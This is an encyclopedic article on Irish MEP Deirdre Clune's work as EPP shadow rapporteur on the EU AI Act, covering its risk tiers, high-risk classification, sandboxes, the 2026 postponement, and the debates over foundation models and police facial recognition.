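# Deirdre Clune and the EU AI Act

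## Clune's career and her role in the AI Act

Deirdre Clune is an Irish politician who represented the south of Ireland in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2019 and from 2020 to 2024. She belongs to Fine Gael, a centre-right party, and sat with the European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's centre-right group. In her second term she was one of the EPP's two main negotiators on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on AI systems.

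Her views on AI mattered mainly because of that job. The EPP Group had 177 members, according to its May 2023 press release *Don't fear AI, but regulate risks*, which made it the largest group, with about a quarter of the seats. The two members in charge of the text came from other groups and needed wording that a majority would accept, so they bargained with Clune and her EPP colleague Axel Voss. But the EPP had no veto, and the other groups twice voted down its attempts to let police identify people by their faces in public places.

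### Engineering, Cork and innovation policy

According to the EPP Group's *Deirdre Clune* biography, Clune qualified as a civil engineer at University College Cork in 1980, worked for the engineering firms Delap & Waller, Roughton & Partners and Arup, and earned a higher diploma in environmental engineering in 1996. Her engineering background was not in computing, and she did not mention it in the group's press releases on the AI Act. It relates more clearly to some of her other work in the Parliament. Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's work, lists urban wastewater and persistent organic pollutants alongside AI in *7 Shadow reports of Deirdre Clune*.

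Clune entered the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, in 1997, succeeding her father, the former foreign minister Peter Barry, in Cork South-Central. She lost the seat in 2002, won it back in 2007 and lost it again in 2011. She also sat on Cork City Council from 1999 to 2007, including a year as Lord Mayor from 2005, and in the Senate, the upper house, from 2011 to 2014. She then moved to the European Parliament. In 2019 she was re-elected to the last of her constituency's five seats, but Ireland could fill that seat only after the United Kingdom left the EU, so her second term began on 1 February 2020.

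Her party posts in Ireland are more directly relevant to AI. From 2001 she covered the environment and consumer affairs for Fine Gael, and from 2007 she was its deputy spokesperson on enterprise, with special responsibility for innovation. In July 2010 she became its spokesperson on innovation and research, and in the Senate she spoke for the party on enterprise, jobs and innovation. In Brussels she joined the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), which deals with EU-wide product rules. She therefore came to AI through business and consumer policy, and her concerns differed from those of members who specialised in policing or civil liberties.

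On 15 November 2023 Clune announced that she would not stand in the following June's European election. The Irish Times' *Veteran MEP Deirdre Clune becomes latest Fine Gael grandee to announce retirement* (2023) described her as one of several senior party figures leaving politics. Clune (2023), in *Statement from Deirdre Clune MEP*, wrote that Europe had taught her that the ability to compromise "is not a weakness". She did not mention the AI Act, although negotiators were about three weeks from a deal on it. Leo Varadkar, then Taoiseach (prime minister) and party leader, did not mention it either in his tribute in the same statement, which highlighted consumer protection, the rights of cancer survivors and her new role on customs reform.

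### What a shadow rapporteur does

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, can each amend a proposal like this one, and both must approve it. Inside the Parliament, a committee does most of the detailed work. It appoints one of its members as rapporteur. According to L24's *Understanding Parliament to the letter*, the rapporteur drafts the Parliament's position and suggests compromises between the political groups. The committee votes on the draft, then the full Parliament does. The Parliament's negotiators then meet the Council and the Commission in closed talks known as trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council vote on the resulting text.

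Each political group also appoints a shadow rapporteur, and Clune held that position on the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *Deirdre Clune* page, a shadow rapporteur follows the progress of a report and negotiates compromise texts with the rapporteur. In *Top-down or bottom-up*, the political scientists Häge and Ringe (2020) describe shadow rapporteurs as important both in working out the Parliament's position and in defending it against the other institutions. From interviews and data on the Parliament of 2009 to 2014, they also conclude that members mostly put themselves forward for the work. That would fit Clune's long interest in innovation policy, but the finding is about the Parliament in general and does not establish how she came to work on the AI Act.

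A shadow rapporteur's role is limited. Under the European Parliament's current rules (2025), the rapporteur prepares the committee's report and presents it to the full Parliament. Shadow rapporteurs can propose wording, offer their political group's support in exchange for changes and advise colleagues how to vote. If the rapporteur refuses a change, the group can still table it as an amendment, but it needs a majority to pass.

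A shadow rapporteur can also reject the result. Svenja Hahn, the shadow rapporteur for the liberal group Renew Europe, opposed the agreement on biometric recognition in public spaces, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported, even though one of the two rapporteurs came from her own group. Clune, by contrast, welcomed the deal.

Some of the publicity around her confused the two jobs. On 14 March 2024, the day after Parliament's final vote, a statement from the EPP's Irish delegation, *World's first rules governing Artificial Intelligence* (EPP Group, 2024), wrongly introduced her as "Lead lawmaker for the drafting of the EU's AI Act". The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian from the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from Renew Europe. The title page of the Parliament's May 2023 report lists both under "Rapporteur" (European Parliament, 2023).

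A few days later, a paid feature in The Irish Times' *Regulating artificial intelligence* (2024) described Clune more accurately as the lead negotiator "for the EPP Group", but it left out Voss, who held the same position. Clune did lead the Parliament's work on a different law, the reform of the EU customs code, and the Parliament happened to vote on her customs report on the same day as the AI Act.

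### The EPP's negotiators

The EPP had two shadow rapporteurs because two committees, IMCO and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), worked on the law jointly. Each committee supplied one rapporteur, Benifei from IMCO and Tudorache from LIBE. Clune negotiated for the EPP in IMCO, and Voss, a German member, did so in LIBE. *Artificial intelligence act*, which Madiega (2024) wrote for the Parliament's research service, lists them among twelve shadow rapporteurs from seven groups.

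Other committees sent opinions, which advise the lead committees but do not bind them. Voss wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion, and Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the EPP, wrote the industry committee's. Clune also had a smaller role as the EPP's shadow rapporteur on the environment and public health committee's opinion of April 2022.

The EPP's press releases suggest how its two negotiators divided the subject in public. In May 2023, Clune spoke about banned and high-risk uses and about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, while Voss spoke about burdens on small companies and police use of biometric recognition. They covered similar topics that December in the EPP Group's *New EU rules for Artificial intelligence allow for innovation and regulate risks* (2023), where Clune defended the regulation of foundation models and Voss warned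 against over-regulation.

Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, does not appear in Madiega's list of shadow rapporteurs, but he argued for the group's biometric amendments when the full Parliament debated the law on 13 June 2023. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying to authorise remote biometric identification* quotes him calling the Commission's original exceptions "very balanced". Speaking to The European Conservative, he also defended the timing of the amendments after other groups disputed the EPP's right to reopen an agreed text. Clune negotiated for the same group, but that alone is not grounds for attributing his arguments to her.

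Voss also worked to win over doubters. Shortly before the final vote, he drew up a ten-point plan for how the Commission could deal with the Act's weak points. Table.Media's *EPP assigns Commission homework for AI regulation* (2024) described the plan as a way to make it easier for EPP members to approve the Act.

### Four tiers of risk

What all these people were negotiating over was, at bottom, a sorting scheme. The AI Act sets obligations according to how much harm a use of AI could do. Madiega describes four tiers:

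- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans these uses. Social scoring, which means classifying people by their behaviour or personal characteristics, is one of them.
- High risk. Companies may sell these systems only if they meet a set of requirements. Software that filters job applications falls here. Its provider has to assess and reduce risks, keep logs and make sure that a human can oversee the system.
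- Limited risk. The main duty is to be open with people. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, for instance, has to label it as artificial.
- Minimal risk. The Act adds no further obligations. A spam filter is a typical case.

The lowest tier is by far the largest. In its questions and answers, reproduced in EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Commission states that most AI systems pose little or no risk. The arguments were therefore about the upper tiers: which uses to ban, which to call high-risk, and how much to require of the companies involved.

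General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, because the same model can draft a birthday message or screen job applicants. The final Act deals with them separately. Providers must publish summaries of the models' training content and comply with EU copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties, such as evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents.

### From proposal to law

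The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) dates the Council's position to December 2022 and the Parliament's to June 2023, by which time ChatGPT had changed the debate.

In April 2023, while the committees were still at work, both rapporteurs and most of the shadow rapporteurs signed an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI* from the European Parliament (2023). Clune was one of the twelve signatories. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, had just called for a six-month halt to the development of powerful AI. The signatories shared some of the institute's concerns but distanced themselves from its "more alarmist statements". They asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to convene a global summit, and warned that inaction could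 widen "the gap between the development of AI and our ability to steer it". The letter is the most direct statement on the dangers of advanced AI that Clune signed during the negotiations, but it is a joint text and she may not have chosen its wording.

The two committees adopted their report on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Only The Left withheld its support as a group, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. On 14 June the full Parliament approved its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the trilogues opened that evening, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric identification*. The EPP had just lost its biometric amendments, but Benifei said a very large majority of the group still backed the report.

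Negotiators reached a political agreement in December. Accounts date it to either the 8th or the 9th because the talks ended around midnight; the EPP issued its press release at 23:41 on the 8th. The Parliament adopted the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Compared with June 2023, abstentions had fallen by almost half, while votes against had risen from 28 to 46. In all three votes, more than 80 per cent of those taking part voted in favour.

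The Council approved the Act on 21 May 2024. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force in August, according to a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing (2021, later updated). Clune's term ended on 15 July, so she had no vote on later decisions about the Act. These included the 2026 deal that moved the main high-risk deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

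### What Clune left on the record

Public evidence of Clune's views is limited. Parltrack's *54 Plenary speeches of Deirdre Clune* covers her second term, and only six of the entries directly concern AI. The first, from February 2020, days after she took her seat, is about automated decision-making and consumer protection. Two more are from debates on AI in May 2021 and May 2022. The other three are from the debate on the AI Act in June 2023, a debate on generative AI the following month, and the last debate on the Act in March 2024. The other sources are a 2021 committee report on AI and the digital single market, for which she was rapporteur; the open letter; a few party statements; and some appearances in the Irish media.

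A speech in the chamber is the best evidence of what Clune herself chose to argue. Press releases also quote her, but a political group issues them to present a common line, and when she says "our proposal" in one, she means the EPP's. The 2021 report is weaker evidence of her personal opinion than it looks, because a committee amends its rapporteur's draft and then votes on it.

The largest gap in the record is the trilogues. The institutions hold these talks in private and publish no verbatim record of them, although the Parliament publishes one of its plenary debates. Readers can compare what Clune said in public with the final Act, but only the people present could say which sentences she proposed in the negotiations, which she resisted and what she gave up in return.

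## Risk tiers and room for innovation

Clune's main argument for regulating AI was as much about trade as about protection. People are reluctant to use technology they do not trust, so even a good product may not sell. Clear rules make trust easier, and if they are strict only where the possible harm is serious, most developers can carry on as before. In the EPP Group's *Make Europe frontrunner in Artificial Intelligence rules* (2021), Clune said, "For AI to be successful in Europe, it needs to be trusted," and asked for "room for innovation" for businesses and start-ups.

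Clune's argument is stronger if it includes a point she left out, that job applicants cannot inspect the software that sorts their applications, and the employer who bought it usually cannot either. A careful developer therefore struggles to prove its care, and a careless one can undercut it on price. A law that binds both removes that advantage, and a single EU law spares them from dealing with 27 national ones. But this works only if the law puts the right systems in the strict category and people can count on the rules taking effect.

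### The 2021 report

Clune made the case at length as rapporteur for an IMCO report on the digital single market and AI. The committee voted on it on 14 April 2021, a week before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The full Parliament adopted it as a resolution on 20 May by 571 votes to 17, with 105 abstentions, according to Mangin's *European Parliament in favour of resolution to improve use of AI*. The resolution set out what members wanted from the Commission but was not binding, and much of it dealt with other matters, such as online marketplaces and venture capital.

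The European Parliament's adopted text, *Digital future of Europe* (2021), called for the toughest requirements on the riskiest applications, including the option of a ban. It asked the Commission to find "an objective methodology for calculating the risk of harm" and to avoid a "restrictive, binary approach". The Act met this request only in part. It has several tiers, but the high-risk requirements apply to a system either in full or not at all. Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends largely on a list of uses, with no calculation of risk.

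For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), members asked the Commission to avoid "unjustified administrative burdens" and to use regulatory sandboxes. They wanted consumers to have a right to know that an AI system was involved, what it might decide, and how to contest and correct the result. They also called for a compulsory notice to anyone dealing with an AI system. Commenting on the vote, Clune told Agence Europe that consumers "need to know when they are interacting with AI". The Act now requires such a notice for chatbots and similar systems.

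The resolution was a compromise, so her own amendments are a better guide to what she wanted. Parltrack's *Activities of Deirdre CLUNE related to 2020/2216(INI)* lists twenty of them, all from January 2021. The site runs deleted and inserted words together and doesn't show co-signers, but several comparisons are clear enough.

| Subject | Clune's wording | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | "a fitness check for SMEs before proposing legislation" | The same |
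| Trust | Lack of trust "can hold back the widespread adoption of AI" | The same |
| Administrative burdens | Keep them "to a minimum" | Keep them "proportionate" |
| New AI rules | "no duplication or new barriers" | "proportionate according to the level of risk" |
| Gaps in existing law | Fill them, to avoid over-regulating AI | Fill them, for "a proportionate and consistent legal framework" |

The resolution kept Clune's claim about trust, but other members softened her attempts to limit regulation. They also changed the tone, replacing "great potential" with "good potential" and "certain risks" with "certain high risks". Mangin still reported that the resolution warned against over-regulation, but the paragraph where Clune had put that warning no longer contained it. The final vote therefore shows wide support for rules scaled to risk, but not necessarily for her wish for as few burdens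 as possible.

Neither Clune nor the resolution offered evidence that regulation makes people use AI more. The claim was only that a lack of trust "can" slow adoption, and the link is plausible. But a rule reassures people only if they know about it and believe that someone enforces it.

### The missing amendments of 2022

Members of the two lead committees then proposed some 3,000 amendments to the AI Act, which they debated on 30 June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. No amendment bearing Clune's name has been found, but she may still have tabled some.

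Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 491 amendments, including one stating that fraud-detection systems should not necessarily count as high-risk. The list gives no co-signers, so there is no basis for attributing any of them to Clune.

Clune may have taken over the file after the June meeting, which could explain the gap. The European Parliament's *MINUTI* (2022), the minutes of that meeting, record Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian member of the EPP, speaking for IMCO and Voss speaking for LIBE. They don't list Clune among the speakers or attendees. Parltrack lists her as a shadow rapporteur on the committees' report by May 2023.

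### How a system becomes high-risk

Clune described the tiers to the full Parliament on 13 June 2023, speaking for the EPP. The European Parliament published the verbatim record under an Irish title, *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)* (2023). She told members that a high-risk system "must meet fairness, transparency and safety requirements" and that the law would prohibit systems with an unacceptable risk. She did not explain how to decide which systems were high-risk, although much of the Act's effect depends on that decision.

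Article 6 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the first decision to the provider, normally the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider works through these steps:

1. It checks whether the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. Many medical devices with AI qualify. If so, the system is high-risk.
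2. If not, it checks Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A listed use is high-risk unless an exemption applies.
3. The exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To use it, the provider must show that the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepares the ground for an assessment.
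4. The exemption is never available if the system profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their performance at work, health or behaviour.

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system, and must register it in an EU database.

A tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant on likely performance and sends the best twenty to a recruiter is high-risk, because Annex III lists software that filters job applications. Scoring people in this way is profiling, so the exemption does not apply, even though a human makes the final choice. The provider must meet the high-risk requirements, which include checking its data for bias and keeping technical documentation. The employer also has duties, such as assigning competent staff to supervise the tool and telling applicants that it is in use.

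A simpler tool might only copy dates and qualifications from each CV into a standard form. If it does not evaluate anyone, its provider has a good claim to the exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member who spoke for The Left in the June 2023 debate, objected to any such exemption. She argued that using AI to decide access to education, assess job applicants or dismiss workers is always high-risk, yet the text would not automatically treat these uses that way. She also wanted a ban on using AI to monitor employees without their consent, and said she could not support the report unless members accepted the changes she and her colleague Cornelia Ernst had tabled.

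Clune had read the text correctly. Under Parliament's June 2023 version, a listed use was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. Marcel Kolaja, who had written the culture committee's opinion, said in the same debate that software for supervising students in exams would be high-risk, but the same condition applied to that use.

The final Act addresses much of her objection, because the profiling rule covers most tools that score or rank people. In another respect, it is weaker than the 2023 text she criticised. Under that text, a provider that thought its system harmless had to notify the national authority, which had three months to object. Under the final Act, the provider decides whether its system is harmless, registers it and goes ahead, and regulators can check only afterwards. This matters most for borderline products. The seller of a tool that summarises job applications might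 call the summaries preparatory, although a recruiter who reads only the summary could reject someone because of what it leaves out.

Clune's own argument supports a reasonable defence of the exemption. Without it, software that sorts CVs by date would be subject to the same duties as software that ranks applicants, which would add cost without making applicants noticeably safer. The weak point is that the provider decides whether its own system is high-risk, and it saves money by deciding that it is not.

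### Sandboxes and small firms

When Clune spoke of supporting innovation in her speech, she mainly meant sandboxes. She described "an ambitious regime to support innovation in Europe" and said that sandboxes would help companies develop AI safely in the most valuable areas. Agence Europe reported that most members who raised sandboxes at the June 2022 committee meeting also stressed their usefulness for developing AI, and Voss expected them to supply data for training systems.

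The Act requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with others. A company applies to the national authority, and the two agree a plan covering the aims, methods and duration of the project. The company then develops and tests its system while officials advise it on the rules and watch for risks. If the company cannot reduce a serious risk, the authority can stop the tests. At the end, the company receives a report it can use as evidence that the finished system complies with the Act.

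A participating company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines for breaking the Act during the project, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. For certain projects in the public interest, such as work on disease or energy, a participant may reuse personal data collected for another purpose. This permission is narrower than what Voss had in mind.

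SMEs have priority in entering a sandbox and normally pay nothing. Outside the sandbox, they can file simpler technical documentation and pay lower fees when a third party assesses their system. Their fines are also capped at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, while the cap for large companies is whichever is higher.

These measures resemble what Clune sought in 2021, although she did not mention small firms in the 2023 speech. However, a sandbox helps only the companies that an authority has the staff to supervise, and it makes the requirements easier to understand without removing any of them.

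Voss thought the whole package fell short. In the same debate, he recalled that the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI had promised two "ecosystems", one of excellence and one of trust. He complained that only trust remained in the text, together with proposals often driven by fear, and that this left the project too unbalanced for Europe to catch up with the world's AI leaders. He called for more exemptions for SMEs and start-ups, and for negotiators to remove overlaps with other EU laws.

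Voss and Clune were negotiating for the same group, and both wanted lighter burdens. But Clune presented trust as the way to innovation, while Voss complained that the Parliament had attended to trust and neglected innovation. He also demanded that the Commission and the standards bodies deliver guidance and technical standards in time. This practical demand turned out to matter more than his general complaint.

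### The postponed deadlines

The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, and companies depend on technical standards to know, for instance, how much testing for bias is enough. The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* of 19 November 2025 argued for postponing them because the standards were late and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the Act. According to the proposal, keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without giving them a reliable way to comply.

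The amending law became known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. This time the EPP supplied one of the two rapporteurs, Arba Kokalari of Sweden, who led for IMCO. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew Europe, led for LIBE, with Voss among the shadow rapporteurs, according to Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*. Kokalari said she wanted "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules" in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. McNamara accepted that governments and companies needed time to prepare, but told Gript that "urgency cannot replace evidence, transparency, or accountability".

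Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* reported that the Parliament's first draft made only minor changes to the Commission's plan. The committees approved their version on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The full Parliament then adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts its position on AI Omnibus*.

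The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline it moved. It delayed duties for the uses in Annex III, including CV screening, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for products under Annex I by a year to 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the omnibus did not roll back anything already in force, and it added new prohibitions, including a ban on "nudification" apps.

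Clune told the Parliament in 2023 that the law would contribute to "building public trust and certainty with AI". The omnibus counts against her claim about certainty, because a company that had budgeted for August 2026 learned only shortly beforehand that it had another 16 months, and a rival that had done nothing was no worse off. But she was describing an earlier text, and she had left the Parliament well before the delay. Supporters of the omnibus also appealed to certainty. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards were available, with the new dates as a backstop, but members insisted on fixed dates so that companies could plan.

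The case against the delay rests on trust, the other half of her argument. Software already screens applicants and grades students, and the people it assesses must now wait longer for the protections that were supposed to justify relying on it. Some may never get those protections from the systems now in use, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems. Postponement also makes the next deadline less credible, because companies have already seen one moved.

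Still, enforcing the rules from the original date without standards would not have protected those people much either. Regulators would have had trouble showing that a company had failed to comply, and careful firms would have paid for advice that the eventual standards might contradict. The delay was defensible by 2026, mainly because the Commission, the standards bodies and some governments had not done the work Voss had asked for three years earlier.

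The omnibus also widened the relief for smaller companies. Under the 2024 Act, a firm lost this relief when it outgrew SME status, which ends at 250 employees. The Commission proposed extending much of it, including simpler documentation and lower fines, to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and meet limits on turnover or assets. The European Parliament backed this to help companies keep growing. The change fits what Clune had asked for in 2021, but it ties the rules to company size, and a CV-screening tool made by a firm of 400 people can treat applicants as unfairly as one made by a larger firm.

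## Foundation models and biometric identification

### Foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended use, which left foundation models largely outside it. A developer trains such a model on very large amounts of text, images or other data, and other companies adapt it to their own purposes. Under the proposal, the maker of a CV-screening tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, while the developer of the model inside it would have had almost no obligations. The Japan Times (2023) found the word "chatbot" only once in the 108-page text, and the references to AI-generated content were mostly about deepfakes. ChatGPT came out nineteen months after the proposal. Tudorache told the Parliament that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm".

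The committees' text of 11 May 2023 placed duties on developers of foundation models, regardless of how the models were later used. Agence Europe reported that developers would have to document their work and assess and limit the risks, or face fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. Providers of generative systems such as ChatGPT would also have to tell users that AI had produced the content, design the system so that it could not generate illegal material, and publish a summary of the copyrighted data used in training. The version the full Parliament adopted in June also required developers to register their models in an EU database before selling them, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

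Clune supported these additions when she spoke for the EPP on 13 June. "The absolute minimum that we need to offer here is transparency," she said, according to the European Parliament's verbatim record. She said people should be able to tell when no human had made what they were looking at, and developers of large models should explain to the companies using them how the models had been trained and built. She also seems to have wanted developers to account for the models' environmental impact, although that sentence is garbled in the record.

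A firm that builds a CV-screening tool on another company's model has to check the tool for bias, but it has never seen the data the model learned from. Unless the developer shares some of that information, the firm has to guess or pay for extensive tests of its own. The high-risk rules therefore depended in practice on the information sharing that Clune requested. But if the model has a serious flaw, information alone does not fix it, and a small firm further down the chain can often do little except choose another supplier. This is the argument for requiring developers to reduce risks as well as describe them, as the Parliament's text did. Clune spoke of "oversight" of these models but did not mention that duty.

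Two other shadow rapporteurs described the same rules differently in the debate. Svenja Hahn of Renew Europe said members had chosen quality standards for general-purpose and generative AI rather than bans or a high-risk label. She warned against "fantasies" of over-regulation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, stressed that the law would set limits for large models "instead of self-regulation", and wanted compulsory environmental standards for systems like ChatGPT.

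All three defended the same compromise, so they differed mostly in emphasis. Clune was somewhere between the other two. A "minimum" leaves room for stricter duties, but she did not say which ones she would accept. Tudorache reported an "overwhelming consensus" among the groups on this part of the text.

A month later, on 13 July, the Parliament debated generative AI and international cooperation. *Embracing the promise and perils of generative AI* (Powell, 2023) reports that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, argued that people should know when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. Clune also spoke, but Parltrack gives only her speech's title and date, and Powell does not mention her, so what she argued is unknown.

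The member states did not all share the Parliament's consensus. In November 2023, near the end of the trilogues, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. They proposed codes of conduct instead, under which developers would publish short "model cards" describing a model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. France and Germany also had their own promising developers to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

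A model card is a form of transparency, so the three governments were not far from Clune's minimum on content. The dispute was over who could enforce transparency. A voluntary code works on companies that care about their reputation, and it is easier to update than a law. But a developer that breaks it risks little, and the firms that depend on the model have no right to the information. There is no known comment by Clune from during the dispute. After the December deal, she defended the regulation of foundation models in the EPP's press release. She thus sided publicly with the supporters of binding rules, but only once the group had an agreement to defend.

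The final Act kept binding rules and arranged them in two levels. Every provider of a general-purpose model must respect copyright, summarise the model's training content, keep technical documentation, and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers of free, open-source models are largely exempt from the last two duties.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The provider must notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. Open-source models get no exemption here. The provider has to:

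- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack.

The threshold is useful because a developer can calculate whether a model will meet it before training is finished. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model that falls below it.

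The basic level is close to what Clune asked for in her June 2023 speech, with copyright added. The stricter level goes well beyond that speech.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. A few weeks earlier the Commission had published a code of practice that independent experts had drafted. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral were among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is optional, as the three governments had wanted in 2023, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the duties in some other way.

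The Commission could not fine anyone under the two-level rules for foundation models until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is somewhat more than the Parliament had proposed. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act devotes an article to the labels Clune demanded. Companies that offer generative AI must put a machine-readable mark in its output identifying it as AI-generated. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the rules are lighter for art and satire. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the omnibus gave companies with generators already on sale a little longer to add the marks.

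Labels help when the danger is deception, because a voter who knows that a video of a minister is fake can discount it. They do much less for someone whose classmates have used an app to turn an ordinary photograph into a nude image, which is just as humiliating even if everyone knows it is fake. In 2026 the omnibus banned AI systems for making such images without consent or for generating child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced the start of the ban in December 2026. The ban fits Clune's view that some uses carry an unacceptable risk, but it also shows the limits of regulating synthetic images mainly through disclosure.

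The June 2023 debate also covered warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Benifei, who opened the debate, said these warnings "often" came from the same big technology companies that feared their own creations. He set the subject aside, saying the law addressed existing risks and not futuristic ones. Others took the warnings more seriously. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, cited a 2022 survey in which, she said, half of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and asked who would board a plane with such odds of crashing. Barry Andrews, an Irish member of Renew Europe, cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning of an existential threat.

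Clune did not raise the subject that day. She signed the April 2023 open letter about very powerful AI, but she did so with eleven others. In March 2024 she said in the EPP Group's Irish statement that AI was "forcefully influencing global security" and changing the balance of power between countries, which is a point about geopolitics, not about losing control of AI. None of her known speeches or statements gives her own view of catastrophic risk. The Act went further than she did in public. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, include loss of human control and help with chemical or biological weapons among the systemic risks developers should consider.

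### Biometric identification

The argument over facial recognition was about a technology the Commission had covered from the start. In remote biometric identification, software turns each face on camera into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for people on a list. This happens as people walk past in "real-time" use, while in "post" use police search recordings afterwards. In the debate, Hahn distinguished this from unlocking a phone with one's face, where the device only checks whether the user is its owner.

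The Commission proposed to ban police from using live biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions: searching for missing children and other specific victims, preventing a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and finding suspects in serious crimes. The third exception applied only to offences that were on the European arrest warrant list and carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. Police would normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first.

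The two committees removed the exceptions. They also banned "post" identification, except for prosecuting serious crimes with a court's authorisation (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). That exception was the compromise with the EPP, which had opposed the live ban throughout the negotiations. In a separate vote on 11 May 2023, the committees confirmed the ban on biometric identification by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions.

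In early June the EPP tabled amendments to restore the Commission's exceptions. According to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying*, this surprised other groups, which thought the EPP had already accepted "post" identification as its part of the compromise. Andreas Schwab, a German member of the EPP, denied any betrayal. He said the group had also asked for separate votes in committee, and that the amendments concerned only two exceptions, for missing children and for terrorism. But they also covered suspects in serious crimes, as The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023) reported.

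Jeroen Lenaers made the most persuasive case for such exceptions. He told the Parliament that 76 per cent of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. A search of recordings after a court has considered the request may come too late. His figure shows why speed matters, but not that live recognition would save many of these children. Within those hours, police would need a usable photograph, cameras in the right place and permission to switch the system on. Still, even a small chance matters greatly to a parent, and a narrow exception would seem to do other people little harm.

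Geoffroy Didier, a French member, was more combative. He accused left-wing groups of putting ideology before safety and said they would have to explain themselves to the public. This was an unfair description of his opponents, since Renew Europe's speakers were prominent among them. Rob Rooken of the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) also opposed both live and later identification, because he thought exceptions for terrorists and lost children would gradually spread to other suspects.

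Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, doubted that the technology would catch the right people. He cited a Pentagon project in which eight soldiers evaded an AI detector, some by somersaulting and others by hiding under cardboard boxes. He argued that people who want to hide will succeed and the innocent will suffer. But that software detected human figures, so the example is little evidence of how well a system matches faces. It is also less relevant to searching for a missing child, who is not trying to hide, than for a terrorist, who can put on a mask.

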